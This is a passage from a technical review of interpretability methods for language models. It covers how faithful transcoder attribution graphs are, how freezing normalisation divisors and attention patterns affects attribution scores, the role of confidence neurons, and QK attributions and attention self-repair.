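A transcoder trained on text with many other Michaels would probably not learn this rule. Ameisen and colleagues hope that it helps to use broad training data and to train the transcoder to match every MLP layer, not just the model's final output. But they accept that even a perfect match on the training data would not guarantee the same function on other inputs.

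The two models may really differ on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Separate transcoders for each layer give a graph with a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduces all of these to features in layer 1, which makes the graph much easier to read. But if the original model does build up the signal over several layers, the shorter graph has the wrong causal structure.

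*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a general objection to judging transcoders by whether their outputs match the original's, because this tests behaviour and can't separate two mechanisms that behave alike in every test. Ameisen and colleagues use a more demanding criterion, mechanistic faithfulness, which is how closely the replacement's responses to perturbations match the original's. This still tests behaviour, but it would expose the transcoder that learned (a + b)/2, which a comparison on the unmodified prompt would not.

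### How faithful are the replacements?

One test runs the transcoder in place of all MLPs, without the frozen quantities or the error terms. This full replacement model gave the 50% next-token agreement. Errors accumulate because errors in one layer change the input of the next.

Other models and prompts give different results. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for the smallest Qwen-3 model on its own task prompts. That figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's, whose test left out easy prompts. For an image classifier, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that performance stayed close to normal when transcoders replaced only the late layers, but fell when they replaced every layer at every position.

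Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the graph predicts the effects of ablations in the original model. To compute the influence of each feature on each later one, they took the absolute values of the edges, rescaled them so that each node's inputs sum to one, multiplied them along each path, and summed the products over all paths. They then ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The Spearman correlation between influence and the change in the downstream feature was 0.72, so the graph ranked the effects fairly well. Because influence has no sign and the correlation uses only ranks, the result doesn't show whether the graph predicts the direction or size of an effect.

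The most direct test of mechanistic faithfulness is to apply the same perturbation to the original model and the local replacement model, then compare how their activations change. One layer after the perturbation, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is as bad as predicting no change. The lowest possible error for a cosine of 0.8 is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so most of the error at this layer seems to come from the direction of the change rather than its size.

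The agreement gets worse with each layer. The predicted size of the change can be badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen divisors cause this error. They froze attention patterns in both models, so the test doesn't measure any error that comes from freezing them. They conclude that their predictions are reasonably good a few layers after a perturbation and much worse many layers after it.

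Ameisen and colleagues' case studies look better than these figures, partly because their tests were less demanding. The team usually perturbed groups of related features, checked whether other groups moved in the expected direction, and chose the layer range with the largest effect. Setting features to zero often wasn't enough to change the output, so they used negative multiples of the original activation. In one experiment, setting a feature that promotes words with "A" as their second letter to −1 times its normal value had only a minor effect, but setting it to −5 times had a visible one.

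Some of these confirmations were also almost guaranteed, because when attention is frozen, suppressing feature A changes the input of feature B through the same fixed weights that produced the edge between them. If the graph has A exciting B, B exciting C and C promoting a word, the informative test is whether C and the word respond as predicted.

The same limitation applies to *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), which traces influence between turns of a conversation. The sign of the edge weight matched the observed change in the target's input in nearly 100% of cases overall and in at least 95% on every graph. The comparison covered the 40 strongest edges per graph, one at a time, so it supports the scores as measures of direct influence but doesn't test longer chains.

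Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, raise a more serious doubt about the features themselves. In the 13 open-source transcoders they studied, many features are close copies of single neurons. These copies account for 58 to 83% of all feature activity in the late layers of the Gemma models. Only the copies responded to small input changes roughly as the original MLP does, as measured by its Jacobian. The other features also varied more between training runs.

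An edge weight is a product of the transcoder's vectors, so if those vectors depend on the training run, the weight does too. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons of each MLP and trained a single linear map to correct the output. This matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, but reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. They infer that part of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without mattering for behaviour. Transcoders still capture specific concepts that neurons don't. For common two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself in 76% of cases, while the best neuron almost never was.

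### Graphs as hypotheses

Ameisen and colleagues use attribution graphs to generate hypotheses about small parts of the mechanism, such as "Feature A activates Feature B, which increases the likelihood of Token X", and then test these in the original model. On this view, a moderately faithful graph is still useful if it leads to hypotheses that hold up when tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that a graph in which a "Texas" feature leads to the answer "Austin" is a hypothesis, which becomes a finding once somebody has carried out the intervention.

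*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses this procedure to study planning. The researchers gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model must already represent the noun. The graphs contained features for "accountant" that fed into features promoting "an". The probability of a correct "an" fell when the researchers set the noun features to zero, and rose sharply when they multiplied those features by five on prompts where the model had failed. Results on prompts that required "a" hardly changed, and multiplying random features didn't help.

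Hanna and Ameisen then tested whether the noun features promote "an" directly or through the intermediate features in the graph. They repeated the interventions with all other features held fixed, so that only direct effects remained. The effects were much weaker, which supports the idea that part of the influence runs through the intermediate features, as the graph shows. A large edge score from the noun features could not have established this.

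Mazur and colleagues tested attribution graphs on an image generator, using annotators who didn't know which intervention they were judging. In one graph, a feature active on the word "dog" had negative edges to cat features, so the researchers guessed that it prevents cats from appearing in dog pictures. Inverting this feature alone on dog prompts produced no cats in 36 images. Suppressing the dog features alone produced one cat. Doing both produced cats in 36% of images, even though the dog features were suppressed less strongly. As the researchers acknowledge, the intervention strengths differed between conditions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the inverted feature's contribution.

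They also compared the graph with a simpler way of choosing features. The image generator tends to make stop signs red even when the prompt asks for white. Suppressing a "red" feature along with three features from its graph gave the requested colour in 82.1% of images, compared with 76.7% when the three were features often active together with the "red" feature. That difference wasn't statistically significant. The graph's features destroyed the object in fewer images (13.8% compared with 21.7%), so in this experiment the edge scores helped to avoid side effects but made little difference to the colour.

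A graph also covers only the output the researcher traces from. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, built two graphs per prompt. One started from the next token, and the other from a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity in the residual stream. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features found only in the toxicity probe's graph cut the probe's score from 103 to 41 and never changed the next token. Removing those found only in the token graph always changed the next token but left the probe's score at 102. For truthfulness in Llama-3.2-1B, however, removing the features found only in the probe's graph had almost no effect on its score.

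It also matters which model the intervention is run on. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) steered features in a model that processes images and text, but ran all experiments with the transcoders in place of the MLPs. Their results show that the features control this replacement model. Testing whether the original model uses the same mechanism would require intervening in the original.

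## Normalisation layers

An attribution graph keeps each normalisation divisor at its value on one prompt. In the real model, the divisor changes whenever the residual stream does. For a stream vector x with n entries, the two common formulas are

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β, where σ = √(mean of (x_i − μ)² + ε)

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/r, where r = √(mean of x_i² + ε)

Here μ is the mean of the entries, γ and β are learned vectors, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

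Most of LayerNorm is linear, so a researcher can fold it into the neighbouring weights. If z is the vector after the division, the next step computes W(γ ⊙ z + β) + b. Multiplying each column of W by the matching entry of γ, and replacing b with Wβ + b, gives the same result without γ or β. Subtracting the mean is also a matrix multiplication, which can be folded into the weights that write to the stream. After folding, only the division remains, and LayerNorm is the same as RMSNorm on a vector whose mean is zero, so the derivation below covers both.

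Suppose a feature with encoder vector e receives the input (e · x)/r, and an attention head adds a vector c to the stream. If e · c = 0, the head doesn't change the numerator, and with a frozen divisor it has no influence on the feature. But the head does change the length of the stream:

|x + c|² = |x|² + 2 x · c + |c|²

This rescales the feature's input and everything else the next layer computes from that position. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, point out that each component therefore affects almost every downstream component. The effect is usually slight when a component's output is small. Adding a vector perpendicular to the stream and a tenth of its length lengthens the stream by only 0.5%.

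### The derivative of the division

Without γ and ε, RMSNorm computes y_i = x_i/r with r = |x|/√n. Raising x_j raises the numerator of y_j, but it also raises r, at a rate of x_j/(n·r), and r divides every output. The quotient rule gives

∂y_i/∂x_j = δ_ij/r − x_i·x_j/(n·r³)

where δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Since n·r² = |x|², the Jacobian is

J = (1/r)(I − xxᵀ/|x|²)

where I is the identity matrix. A small change perpendicular to x passes through as if the divisor were constant. A change along x has no effect, because the numerator and the divisor grow at the same rate.

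Multiplying J by x gives (1/r)(x − x) = 0. Gradient times activation, summed over all entries of x, is therefore zero for every output. By the chain rule, the same is true of anything downstream that depends on x only through this normalisation. At the end of the model, for example, x is the sum of the embedding and everything the heads and MLPs have added, so their direct gradient-times-activation scores for any logit sum to zero, however large the logit is.

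Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) showed in *XAI for Transformers* that, for LayerNorm with ε included, the input scores add up to the sum of the output scores multiplied by ε/(ε + variance of x). With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, this factor is about 1/100,000. They propose treating the divisor r as a constant, which makes the Jacobian I/r, and the input scores then add up to the sum of the output scores. This is true of any linear function without a constant term, so it isn't evidence that the resulting scores are correct.

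### A two-entry example

Let x = (3, 4). Its root mean square is r = √(25/2) ≈ 3.536, and dividing each entry by r gives outputs of 0.849 and 1.131. Setting the second entry to zero lowers r to 2.121, so the first output rises to 1.414 even though the first entry is still 3. The table gives the scores of both entries for the first output.

| Score | First entry | Second entry | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
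| Ablation effect | 0.849 | −0.566 | 0.283 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.543 | −0.543 | 0 |
| The same with a frozen divisor | 0.849 | 0 | 0.849 |
| Integrated gradients from zero, ε = 0.00001 | 4.494 | −3.645 | 0.849 |
| Integrated gradients from zero, ε = 0.000001 | 5.119 | −4.270 | 0.849 |

The frozen score for the second entry is zero, but deleting that entry raises the output by 0.566. The full gradient predicts a rise of 0.543. The frozen score is more accurate for the first entry. Deleting that entry makes the output zero whatever the divisor is, a drop of 0.849. The frozen score gives this drop exactly, while the full gradient predicts a drop of only 0.543.

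Integrated gradients from a zero baseline have a different problem. Shrinking x hardly changes the output until x is almost zero, so nearly all of the change happens at the very start of the path. With ε = 0.00001, the output reaches 99.6% of its final value in the first 1% of the path. A midpoint sum with 50 points therefore recovers less than 2% of the change.

Computing the integral exactly restores completeness, but the individual scores are still hard to interpret. Close to zero, the slopes with respect to the two entries are very large and almost cancel. Making ε ten times smaller leaves the output at (3, 4) almost unchanged but moves the scores from 4.494 and −3.645 to 5.119 and −4.270. As ε shrinks further, the magnitudes of both scores grow without limit. A baseline taken from another prompt avoids this, provided the path doesn't pass close to zero.

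These approximations are unnecessary for a single normalisation, because the formula is a complete functional description of the step. If a researcher knows the vector c that an intervention adds, the equation for |x + c|² gives the new divisor and hence the exact new output. The approximations are useful when a change passes through many layers, each with its own divisor.

### Direct logit attribution

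Direct logit attribution is a common method that freezes only the final divisor. Each logit is then a sum of one term per component (plus any constants):

score of component c for token t = (c · u_t)/σ

where c is the component's output after centring and u_t is the unembedding vector of the token. The score covers only the component's direct effect on the logits.

Baroni and colleagues compared these scores with exact direct effects. For each attention head in GPT-2 Small, they subtracted the head's output from the final stream, normalised again and recorded the change in the correct token's logit. On 1,000 text sequences, the average error was 49% of the average direct effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). All of this error comes from freezing the divisor, which is the method's only approximation.

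The figure may overstate the problem for some uses. A changed divisor can shift all logits by a similar amount, which has little effect on the softmax output. The error could therefore be smaller for the difference between two logits, but the comparison didn't measure this.

### GPT-2 without normalisation

To see how much a model depends on the division, Baroni and colleagues removed it from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced each divisor with a constant, the average standard deviation at that point in the model, and fine-tuned the model. Replacing all the divisors at once damaged the model so badly that fine-tuning could not restore it. They therefore replaced one at a time and trained for some steps in between, starting with the MLPs' divisors and ending with the one before the unembedding. They also added a loss term to keep the stream's standard deviation similar across token positions.

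The table gives the resulting losses on a filtered version of the Pile, a large text collection. The filter removed sequences containing tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning data.

| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Original loss | Loss without normalisation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 2.790 | 2.876 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 2.539 | 2.635 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 2.435 | 2.516 | 0.081 |
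| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 2.374 | 2.399 | 0.025 |

These increases are small, but longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap to control models that had the same training and kept their normalisation. On the unfiltered Pile, the altered GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130 because it was extremely overconfident on a few sequences, but its median loss was 1.09, compared with 1.01 for the original.

In the altered GPT-2 Small, the error of direct logit attribution necessarily fell from 49% to 0%, because with a constant divisor the score and the exact direct effect are the same calculation.

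Nanda found that attribution patching works badly when the patch replaces the whole residual stream at a position, and named LayerNorm as one reason. The Jacobian shows why this is plausible. Replacing (3, 4) with (−3, −4) flips the sign of both outputs, but the change points along x, so the gradient predicts no effect. Nanda had expected patches close to the last layer to work almost perfectly, since little computation is left there, and was surprised that they didn't.

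Removing normalisation from GPT-2 Small did not improve attribution patching, though it should have if the division were the main cause. Baroni and colleagues tested this with 480 prompts of the John and Mary type, patching the residual stream before each layer. They compared the altered model with a control that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its normalisation. The total error per layer was on average 0.026 higher without normalisation, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers.

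By elimination, the attention patterns and the neurons' activation functions can produce errors of this size on their own. The division may still contribute to the errors in the original model, since the altered model may have become more nonlinear elsewhere while adapting, and the test covers only one task on the smallest GPT-2. But normalisation alone can't explain the network's overall curvature, which makes attribution patching inaccurate.

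*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), which modifies attribution patching, helps to narrow down the cause. It froze the divisors and made the activation functions linear by holding each neuron's ratio of output to input at its current value, but left the attention patterns as they were. The table shows how well the estimates correlated with real patches on 100 prompt pairs of the same type.

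| Model and patched activation | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, residual stream | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Small, attention outputs | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Large, MLP outputs | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Gemma2-2B, residual stream | 0.391 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B, residual stream | 0.230 | 0.549 |

Gemma2 and Qwen2 are newer models with RMSNorm. Their MLPs multiply two signals, which required a further rule. The gains can't come from a better treatment of attention, because the method doesn't change it. Since removing normalisation alone didn't help in GPT-2 Small, the activation functions are the more likely source. But Rezaei Jafari and colleagues didn't test the rules separately, so some of the gain may come from freezing the divisor. Freezing should suit this kind of patch, because streams from two similar prompts probably have similar lengths. Deleting a component can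 change the length more, as the example with (3, 4) shows.

### Neurons that set the model's confidence

Nanda considered it principled to freeze the divisor as long as the model doesn't use normalisation to compute anything, and left open whether models do. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that they do. Some neurons in the last layer, known as entropy or confidence neurons, affect the output mainly by changing the final divisor.

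Suppose only two tokens are plausible, with logits of 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 88% and 12%. A neuron then adds a large vector in a direction that the unembedding maps to almost zero. If this doubles the length of the residual stream, normalisation reduces the logits to 1 and 0. The first token is still more likely, but its probability falls to 73%.

For such a neuron, c · u_t is close to zero for every token, so direct logit attribution makes it look irrelevant. In the (3, 4) example, the second entry plays this role for the first output.

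Computing the full gradient helps only if the neuron's vector isn't perpendicular to the current stream. At x = (3, 0), the slope of the first output with respect to the second entry is zero, so the gradient predicts no change when the second entry is raised to 4, but that output falls from 1.414 to 0.849. Attribution patching can therefore miss a confidence neuron if it takes the gradient from a run where the neuron is inactive, even when the divisor isn't frozen.

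Stolfo and colleagues identified these neurons in GPT-2 Small by looking for neurons with unusually large output weights but almost the same effect on every logit. Training penalises large weights, so they would be unlikely to persist in neurons that did nothing. The unembedding maps about 12 of the residual stream's 768 directions to nearly zero, and the neurons write almost exclusively into those.

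They then replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss twice, once with the divisor recomputed and once with it frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two measurements hardly differed. For six confidence neurons, the effect was much larger with the divisor recomputed, and in some cases freezing removed most of it. They had chosen the six by their weights rather than their effects, so the comparison isn't circular. They also found similar neurons in other models of up to 7 billion parameters, including LLaMA2 7B, which uses RMSNorm.

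The neurons seem to work as a hedge. When a text repeats an earlier passage, they make the model less certain that the repetition will continue. This raises the loss slightly when the model is right and lowers it when the model is confidently wrong.

The GPT-2 models without normalisation support this account. Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages. This changed the loss of the original model but had no effect in the version without normalisation. That version was also overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over tokens, was 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original. Baroni and colleagues suspect that losing the effect of these neurons explains only part of the overconfidence.

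Entropy neurons may affect more than confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examined how several models, including Llama-3-8B, handle conflicts between information in the prompt and knowledge from training. Ablating entropy neurons changed which source the model used, and did so more often than ablating random sets of neurons. Multiplying all logits by the same positive factor can't change which token is most likely, so these neurons probably also have some direct effect on the logits.

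A result on newer models makes such a direct effect plausible. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) held the final divisor fixed and changed the stream only within the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. In ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models, these changes moved the logits less than random changes of the same length, but on average they changed the predicted probabilities several times as much. Most tokens hardly differ along these directions, but the few plausible next tokens do. For example, after "She poured the milk into the", a small shift between "cup" and "glass" can decide the prediction. Xu's changes affected the prediction more than random changes did in only 47 to 68% of texts.

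A frozen score may therefore detect part of what a confidence neuron does if the researcher traces the difference between the two leading tokens, even though the neuron's average effect over the vocabulary is close to zero. Xu didn't test this on confidence neurons. The 5% band is also wider than the roughly 1% of directions that Stolfo and colleagues used for LLaMA2 7B, so the two results may partly concern different directions.

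## Attention

Freezing an attention pattern fixes a weight for every pair of positions in every head, whereas freezing a normalisation divisor fixes only one number per position. On many prompts, the attention weights determine the model's answer.

An attention head computes two functions. One determines what the head moves between positions, and is linear once the pattern is fixed. The other determines the pattern itself, through a softmax over scores of the form

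a(i,j) = (x(i) · W_Q) · (x(j) · W_K) / √k

where x is the normalised stream and k is the number of entries in a query. This score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in x(i) if x(j) stays fixed, and the other way round.

Together, the two functions are a complete functional description of a head, but in terms of whole stream vectors. The hard part is restating them in terms of features a person can understand.

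### What a frozen pattern hides

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Anthropic's original attribution graph for this prompt has a strong edge from "Sally" features on the earlier name to the output "Sally". The edge correctly shows where the information came from, but it doesn't explain why the heads attended to that token. Its score is computed with the attention pattern frozen, so it doesn't depend on the second "Aunt" and would stay the same if "Doctor" replaced that word under the same pattern.

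In another prompt, the model must choose the year World War II ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. It answers "B", and the graph traces this to "B" features on the token "B". The same copying step would have produced "A" if the heads had attended to "A", so the choice depends entirely on where the heads attend, which the graph leaves out.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, concede that neither graph is a useful explanation. Treating attention patterns as constants is still common. Mazur and colleagues do so, and describe breaking the patterns down into features as a separate and harder problem.

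### Splitting the score into pairs of features

With a sparse autoencoder, one can write the stream at each position as a sum of feature vectors, a bias and an error term. Because the attention score is bilinear, one can insert these sums on both sides and multiply out. A feature at the query position with activation p and decoder vector d, and a feature at the key position with activation q and decoder vector e, together contribute

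p · q · c, where c = (d · W_Q) · (e · W_K) / √k

These terms, along with those for the biases and errors, add up to the exact score. Kamath and colleagues call them QK attributions. The coefficient c depends only on the weights, except that normalisation adds a divisor for each position. In the many models that use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys according to their position, c also depends on the distance between the two tokens.

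If p = 2, q = 3 and c = 0.5, the pair contributes 3 to the score. Removing either feature removes all 3, as with the product ab in the earlier tables. Scoring the pair as a unit avoids dividing the 3 between them. The formula also predicts the contribution at other activations, so halving p lowers it to 1.5. QK attributions therefore add information about the function, at least up to the softmax.

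The number of terms can be a problem: with 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for a single pair of tokens. But a few pairs may account for most of the score. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which used a sparse dictionary trained on several layers at once, found quite sparse interactions on an example text, with one pair much stronger than any other.

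### Which heads carry an edge

Explaining a head's pattern is only useful if the head matters for the edge in question. Kamath and colleagues therefore compute head loadings, which divide the attention part of each edge among the heads that carry it. For a source feature with activation a_s and vector v_s, and a target feature with a_t and v_t, the loading of a head is

a_s · a_t · A(i,j) · (v_s · W_V · W_O · v_t)

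The original graphs don't allow this because their edges can span many layers. With 12 heads per layer, a signal can cross each layer in 13 ways (through one of the heads or straight along the residual stream), so it can cross five layers in about 370,000 ways.

To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge then has an attention part, an MLP part and a part that stays in the residual stream. But the paths between features now run through the MLPs again, so the scores for those paths are gradients of a nonlinear function and may hold only close to the given prompt. The researchers also tried two alternatives, sparse autoencoders on attention outputs and a transcoder-like replacement for attention layers. Both accumulated more error across layers, and error nodes dominated the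 resulting graphs.

### Aunt Sally and 1945 again

For the "Sally" prompt, a few heads carried the edges from the name to the output. Their QK attributions suggest two overlapping rules: any name gets a high score, and the name of an aunt or uncle gets a higher one.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on the "Sally" token, but only from the keys of the relevant heads. This affected where the heads attended but not what information they could copy. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead, which is good evidence for the second rule.

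The researchers had to steer roughly 3 to 10% of all heads to get this result. When they froze the patterns of the remaining heads, steering fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", heads in later layers start attending to it. Removing the feature from a single head would then understate its importance.

The explanation also requires the "Sally" token to contain the information that it is an aunt's name. Earlier heads supply this information by attending from "Sally" to the preceding "Aunt". The largest contribution to their attention scores comes from a "first name" feature in the query paired with a "title preceding a name" feature in the key.

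In the question about 1945, the important key-side feature was "correct answer", active on the tokens of option B. It interacted with the query's bias, which makes these heads generally attend to correct answers, and with a query-side feature that *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) labels "about to say an answer to a multiple choice question". Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features on option B, and in two further experiments also strengthened them on A or C. They report that these experiments confirmed the mechanism. They could not work out how the model knows that 1945 is correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

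In some cases, most of the explanation lies in which heads carry the edges. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, similar features on "banana" feed the features that lead to the answer, so the source features don't explain the difference. But the edges run through separate sets of heads. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the scores of one set and lowers those of the other, while "red" and "banana" does the reverse. Steering one "red" feature up and one "yellow" feature down in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to retrieve the banana's colour and then compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of that.

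*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) supports the approach with a similar analysis of a different model, which was trained to use sparser attention. It studied how the model produces the opposite of "large". Five key–query pairs in late layers carried 80% of the absolute attribution from the "large" features to the output "small", and features for "opposite" were among the main influences on the keys. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kamath and colleagues suppressed "opposite" features in the queries on a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" (small), and the model began to predict synonyms of "petit" instead of "grand" (big).

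### From pairs to a rule

A large contribution to one score doesn't guarantee a large attention weight, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. If a feature pair adds 3 to the score of "Sally" and other pairs add 3 to the score of every other token, the attention pattern stays the same. Kamath and colleagues can list the pairs for every position, including pairs that lower the score, but have no automatic way to find the competitors that matter.

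*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* solves part of this problem by splitting each query and each key into its mean and the part specific to the token, which gives four terms per score. For a given query, the two terms that contain the mean key are the same at every key position, so they cancel in the softmax and don't affect the attention pattern. Of the remaining two, one shows which tokens the head tends to attend to whatever the query is, and the other shows how this particular query changes that.

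Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, use the same property to score whole components. They measure how much a component's contribution to a head's scores varies across key positions, so a constant contribution counts as zero. To test this measure, they removed components' outputs from the input to downstream attention layers or MLPs. Within a layer, the rank correlations between the scores and the resulting damage were between 0.72 and 0.96 for models of 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. This variation is therefore a good measure of a component's strength, but a single number doesn't identify which tokens gain attention. Chen and colleagues also found that some first-layer components get a large share of the credit for an answer whether or not the prompt contains the task, so a large contribution isn't necessarily specific to the task.

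A list of pairs from one prompt also doesn't establish a rule for other prompts, as Luger and colleagues show with an early head in the same model. The tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 after the first digit, and the head attends from the last three digits to the "1". QK attributions for individual years show a feature for the three digits interacting with a feature for the "1", and this interaction seems to cover all of these years. But when the researchers varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had shown this limit.

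The rule from the 1945 prompt was too narrow. The examples that most strongly activated one of the answer-selecting heads included no multiple-choice questions. In general, the head seems to find content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. Luger and colleagues don't yet have a description of the head precise enough to test on every example.

They learned more about a head that attends between places. They wrote 185 sentences listing five cities as "all cities in" some country, with one foreign city in each list. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. The head's weights explain this, because they map a country's query and its own cities' keys to opposing directions. This functional description has a stated domain and makes falsifiable predictions, but it covers only part of the head's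 behaviour on ordinary text.

Studying single pairs of tokens can also miss a rule such as "attend to A if it is present and otherwise to B". A head can implement this rule by always scoring A higher than B. The "otherwise" comes from competition in the softmax, not from any individual pair of features.

Single heads may be the wrong unit. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weight matrices of a small four-layer language model into simple pieces, and the pieces in attention layers typically span several heads. One query piece, active on forms of "to be", interacts with a key piece to detect those forms together with "it". *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* finds small subspaces shared by queries and keys, some of which correspond to semantic categories. Both approaches derive their parts from the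 query–key computation itself rather than from a dictionary trained on the residual stream.

### Saturated attention

QK attributions stop before the softmax. To estimate the effect on the output, a gradient method has to differentiate through the softmax, which causes large errors if the softmax is saturated.

Suppose a head can attend to two keys, with scores of 6 and 0. The first key's weight is 1/(1 + e⁻⁶) = 0.9975. If a patch lowers its score by 6, both scores are 0 and the weight drops by 0.4975 to 0.5. The slope of the weight with respect to the score, before the patch, is 0.9975 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.0025, so the gradient estimate of the drop is 6 × 0.0025 = 0.015, which is about 34 times too small.

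Taking the gradient from the other run gives the opposite error. When both scores are 0, the first weight is 0.5 and the slope is 0.25, so by linear extrapolation, raising the first score by 6 should add 1.5 to the weight. The predicted weight of 2 is impossible, because attention weights can't exceed 1.

To fix this, Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax exactly for each patched query or key and use the gradient only for the steps after it. For a patched query at position i,

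estimate = Σ_j (patched A(i,j) − clean A(i,j)) · slope of the metric in A(i,j)

For a patched key, the correction sums this expression over all positions i that can attend to it. In the two-key example, the recomputed change in the weight is 0.4975, so any remaining error comes from later steps. Computing the correction for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

A comparison of estimated and true rankings in Pythia-12B, on a prompt pair about the countries of two cities, showed that plain attribution patching missed many important queries and keys, often when the patch changed an attention weight considerably. Recomputing the softmax removed most of these misses, and correcting for cancelling effects contributed less. Recomputing the softmax clearly improves the measured strength but adds no information about the function, since the softmax formula was known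 beforehand and the estimate still doesn't show why the query and key matched.

### Self-repair inside attention

*GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where a small gradient is accurate but arguably misleading. When a head attends to several positions that contain the same information, lowering the score of one makes the softmax shift weight to the others, so the output hardly changes. The paper calls this attention self-repair.

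For example, take three positions with values 1, 1 and 0:

| Scores | Attention weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 0 | 0.499, 0.499, 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0, 6, 0 | 0.002, 0.995, 0.002 | 0.998 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.667 |

Lowering one score reduces the output by about 0.001, but lowering both reduces it by 0.332. The pattern is the same as for min(1, a + b), where either input is enough.

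The slope of a head's output shows why the gradient is small here and in the saturated case. If v_j is the value at position j and o is the head's output, the slope in the score of position j is

A_j · (v_j − o)

The value v_j is close to the output o both in saturated attention, where one position supplies nearly the whole output, and in self-repair, where several positions have the same value. A large change to one score has a large effect in saturated attention but almost none in self-repair. Recomputing the softmax therefore corrects the estimate for saturated attention and leaves it small for self-repair, where an actual single ablation would also show a small effect.

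Edin and colleagues want a larger score in the second case too. Their method, gradient interaction modifications (GIM), leaves the forward pass alone and changes the backward pass in three ways:

- It recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2, which halves all scores before the exponentials. This spreads the weights more evenly, so v_j and o differ more. In the example, the slope for the first score grows by a factor of about 10 or 20, depending on whether one also divides by the temperature.
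- It freezes the normalisation divisors.
- It halves the gradient wherever two signals multiply, such as queries and keys. For the product ab at (1, 1), this gives each input 0.5 instead of 1, the same as integrated gradients.

Self-repair seems to be common. In many heads, Edin and colleagues ablated the two largest attention scores both separately and together, and the joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects.

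They then compared attribution methods on seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and six text-classification datasets. One of their measures, comprehensiveness, removes the highest-scoring tokens cumulatively and averages the drop in the model's output. On a fact-checking dataset with LLaMA-3.2 1B, GIM scored 0.62, gradient times activation 0.39 and integrated gradients 0.28. AttnLRP, an earlier method with its own backward rules, scored 0.60, and on Qwen-2.5 1.5B it outperformed GIM, 0.61 to 0.51. GIM had the best results on most combinations of model and dataset, but its lead over AttnLRP was often small.

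For internal activations, GIM clearly outperformed the alternatives in early layers, while integrated gradients did slightly better in middle and late layers. The comparison included the recomputed softmax of Kramár and colleagues, which Edin and colleagues criticise for ignoring the normalisation inside the softmax. This criticism seems mistaken, because the formula above includes the changed weights of all positions.

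It is also uncertain how much the treatment of self-repair contributes. Freezing the divisors and halving the gradients already improved the results substantially. Adding the higher temperature improved them further on most models, but sometimes made them worse on Qwen-2.5 1.5B. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the temperature changes the gradient in other ways, so they can't attribute the gain to self-repair.

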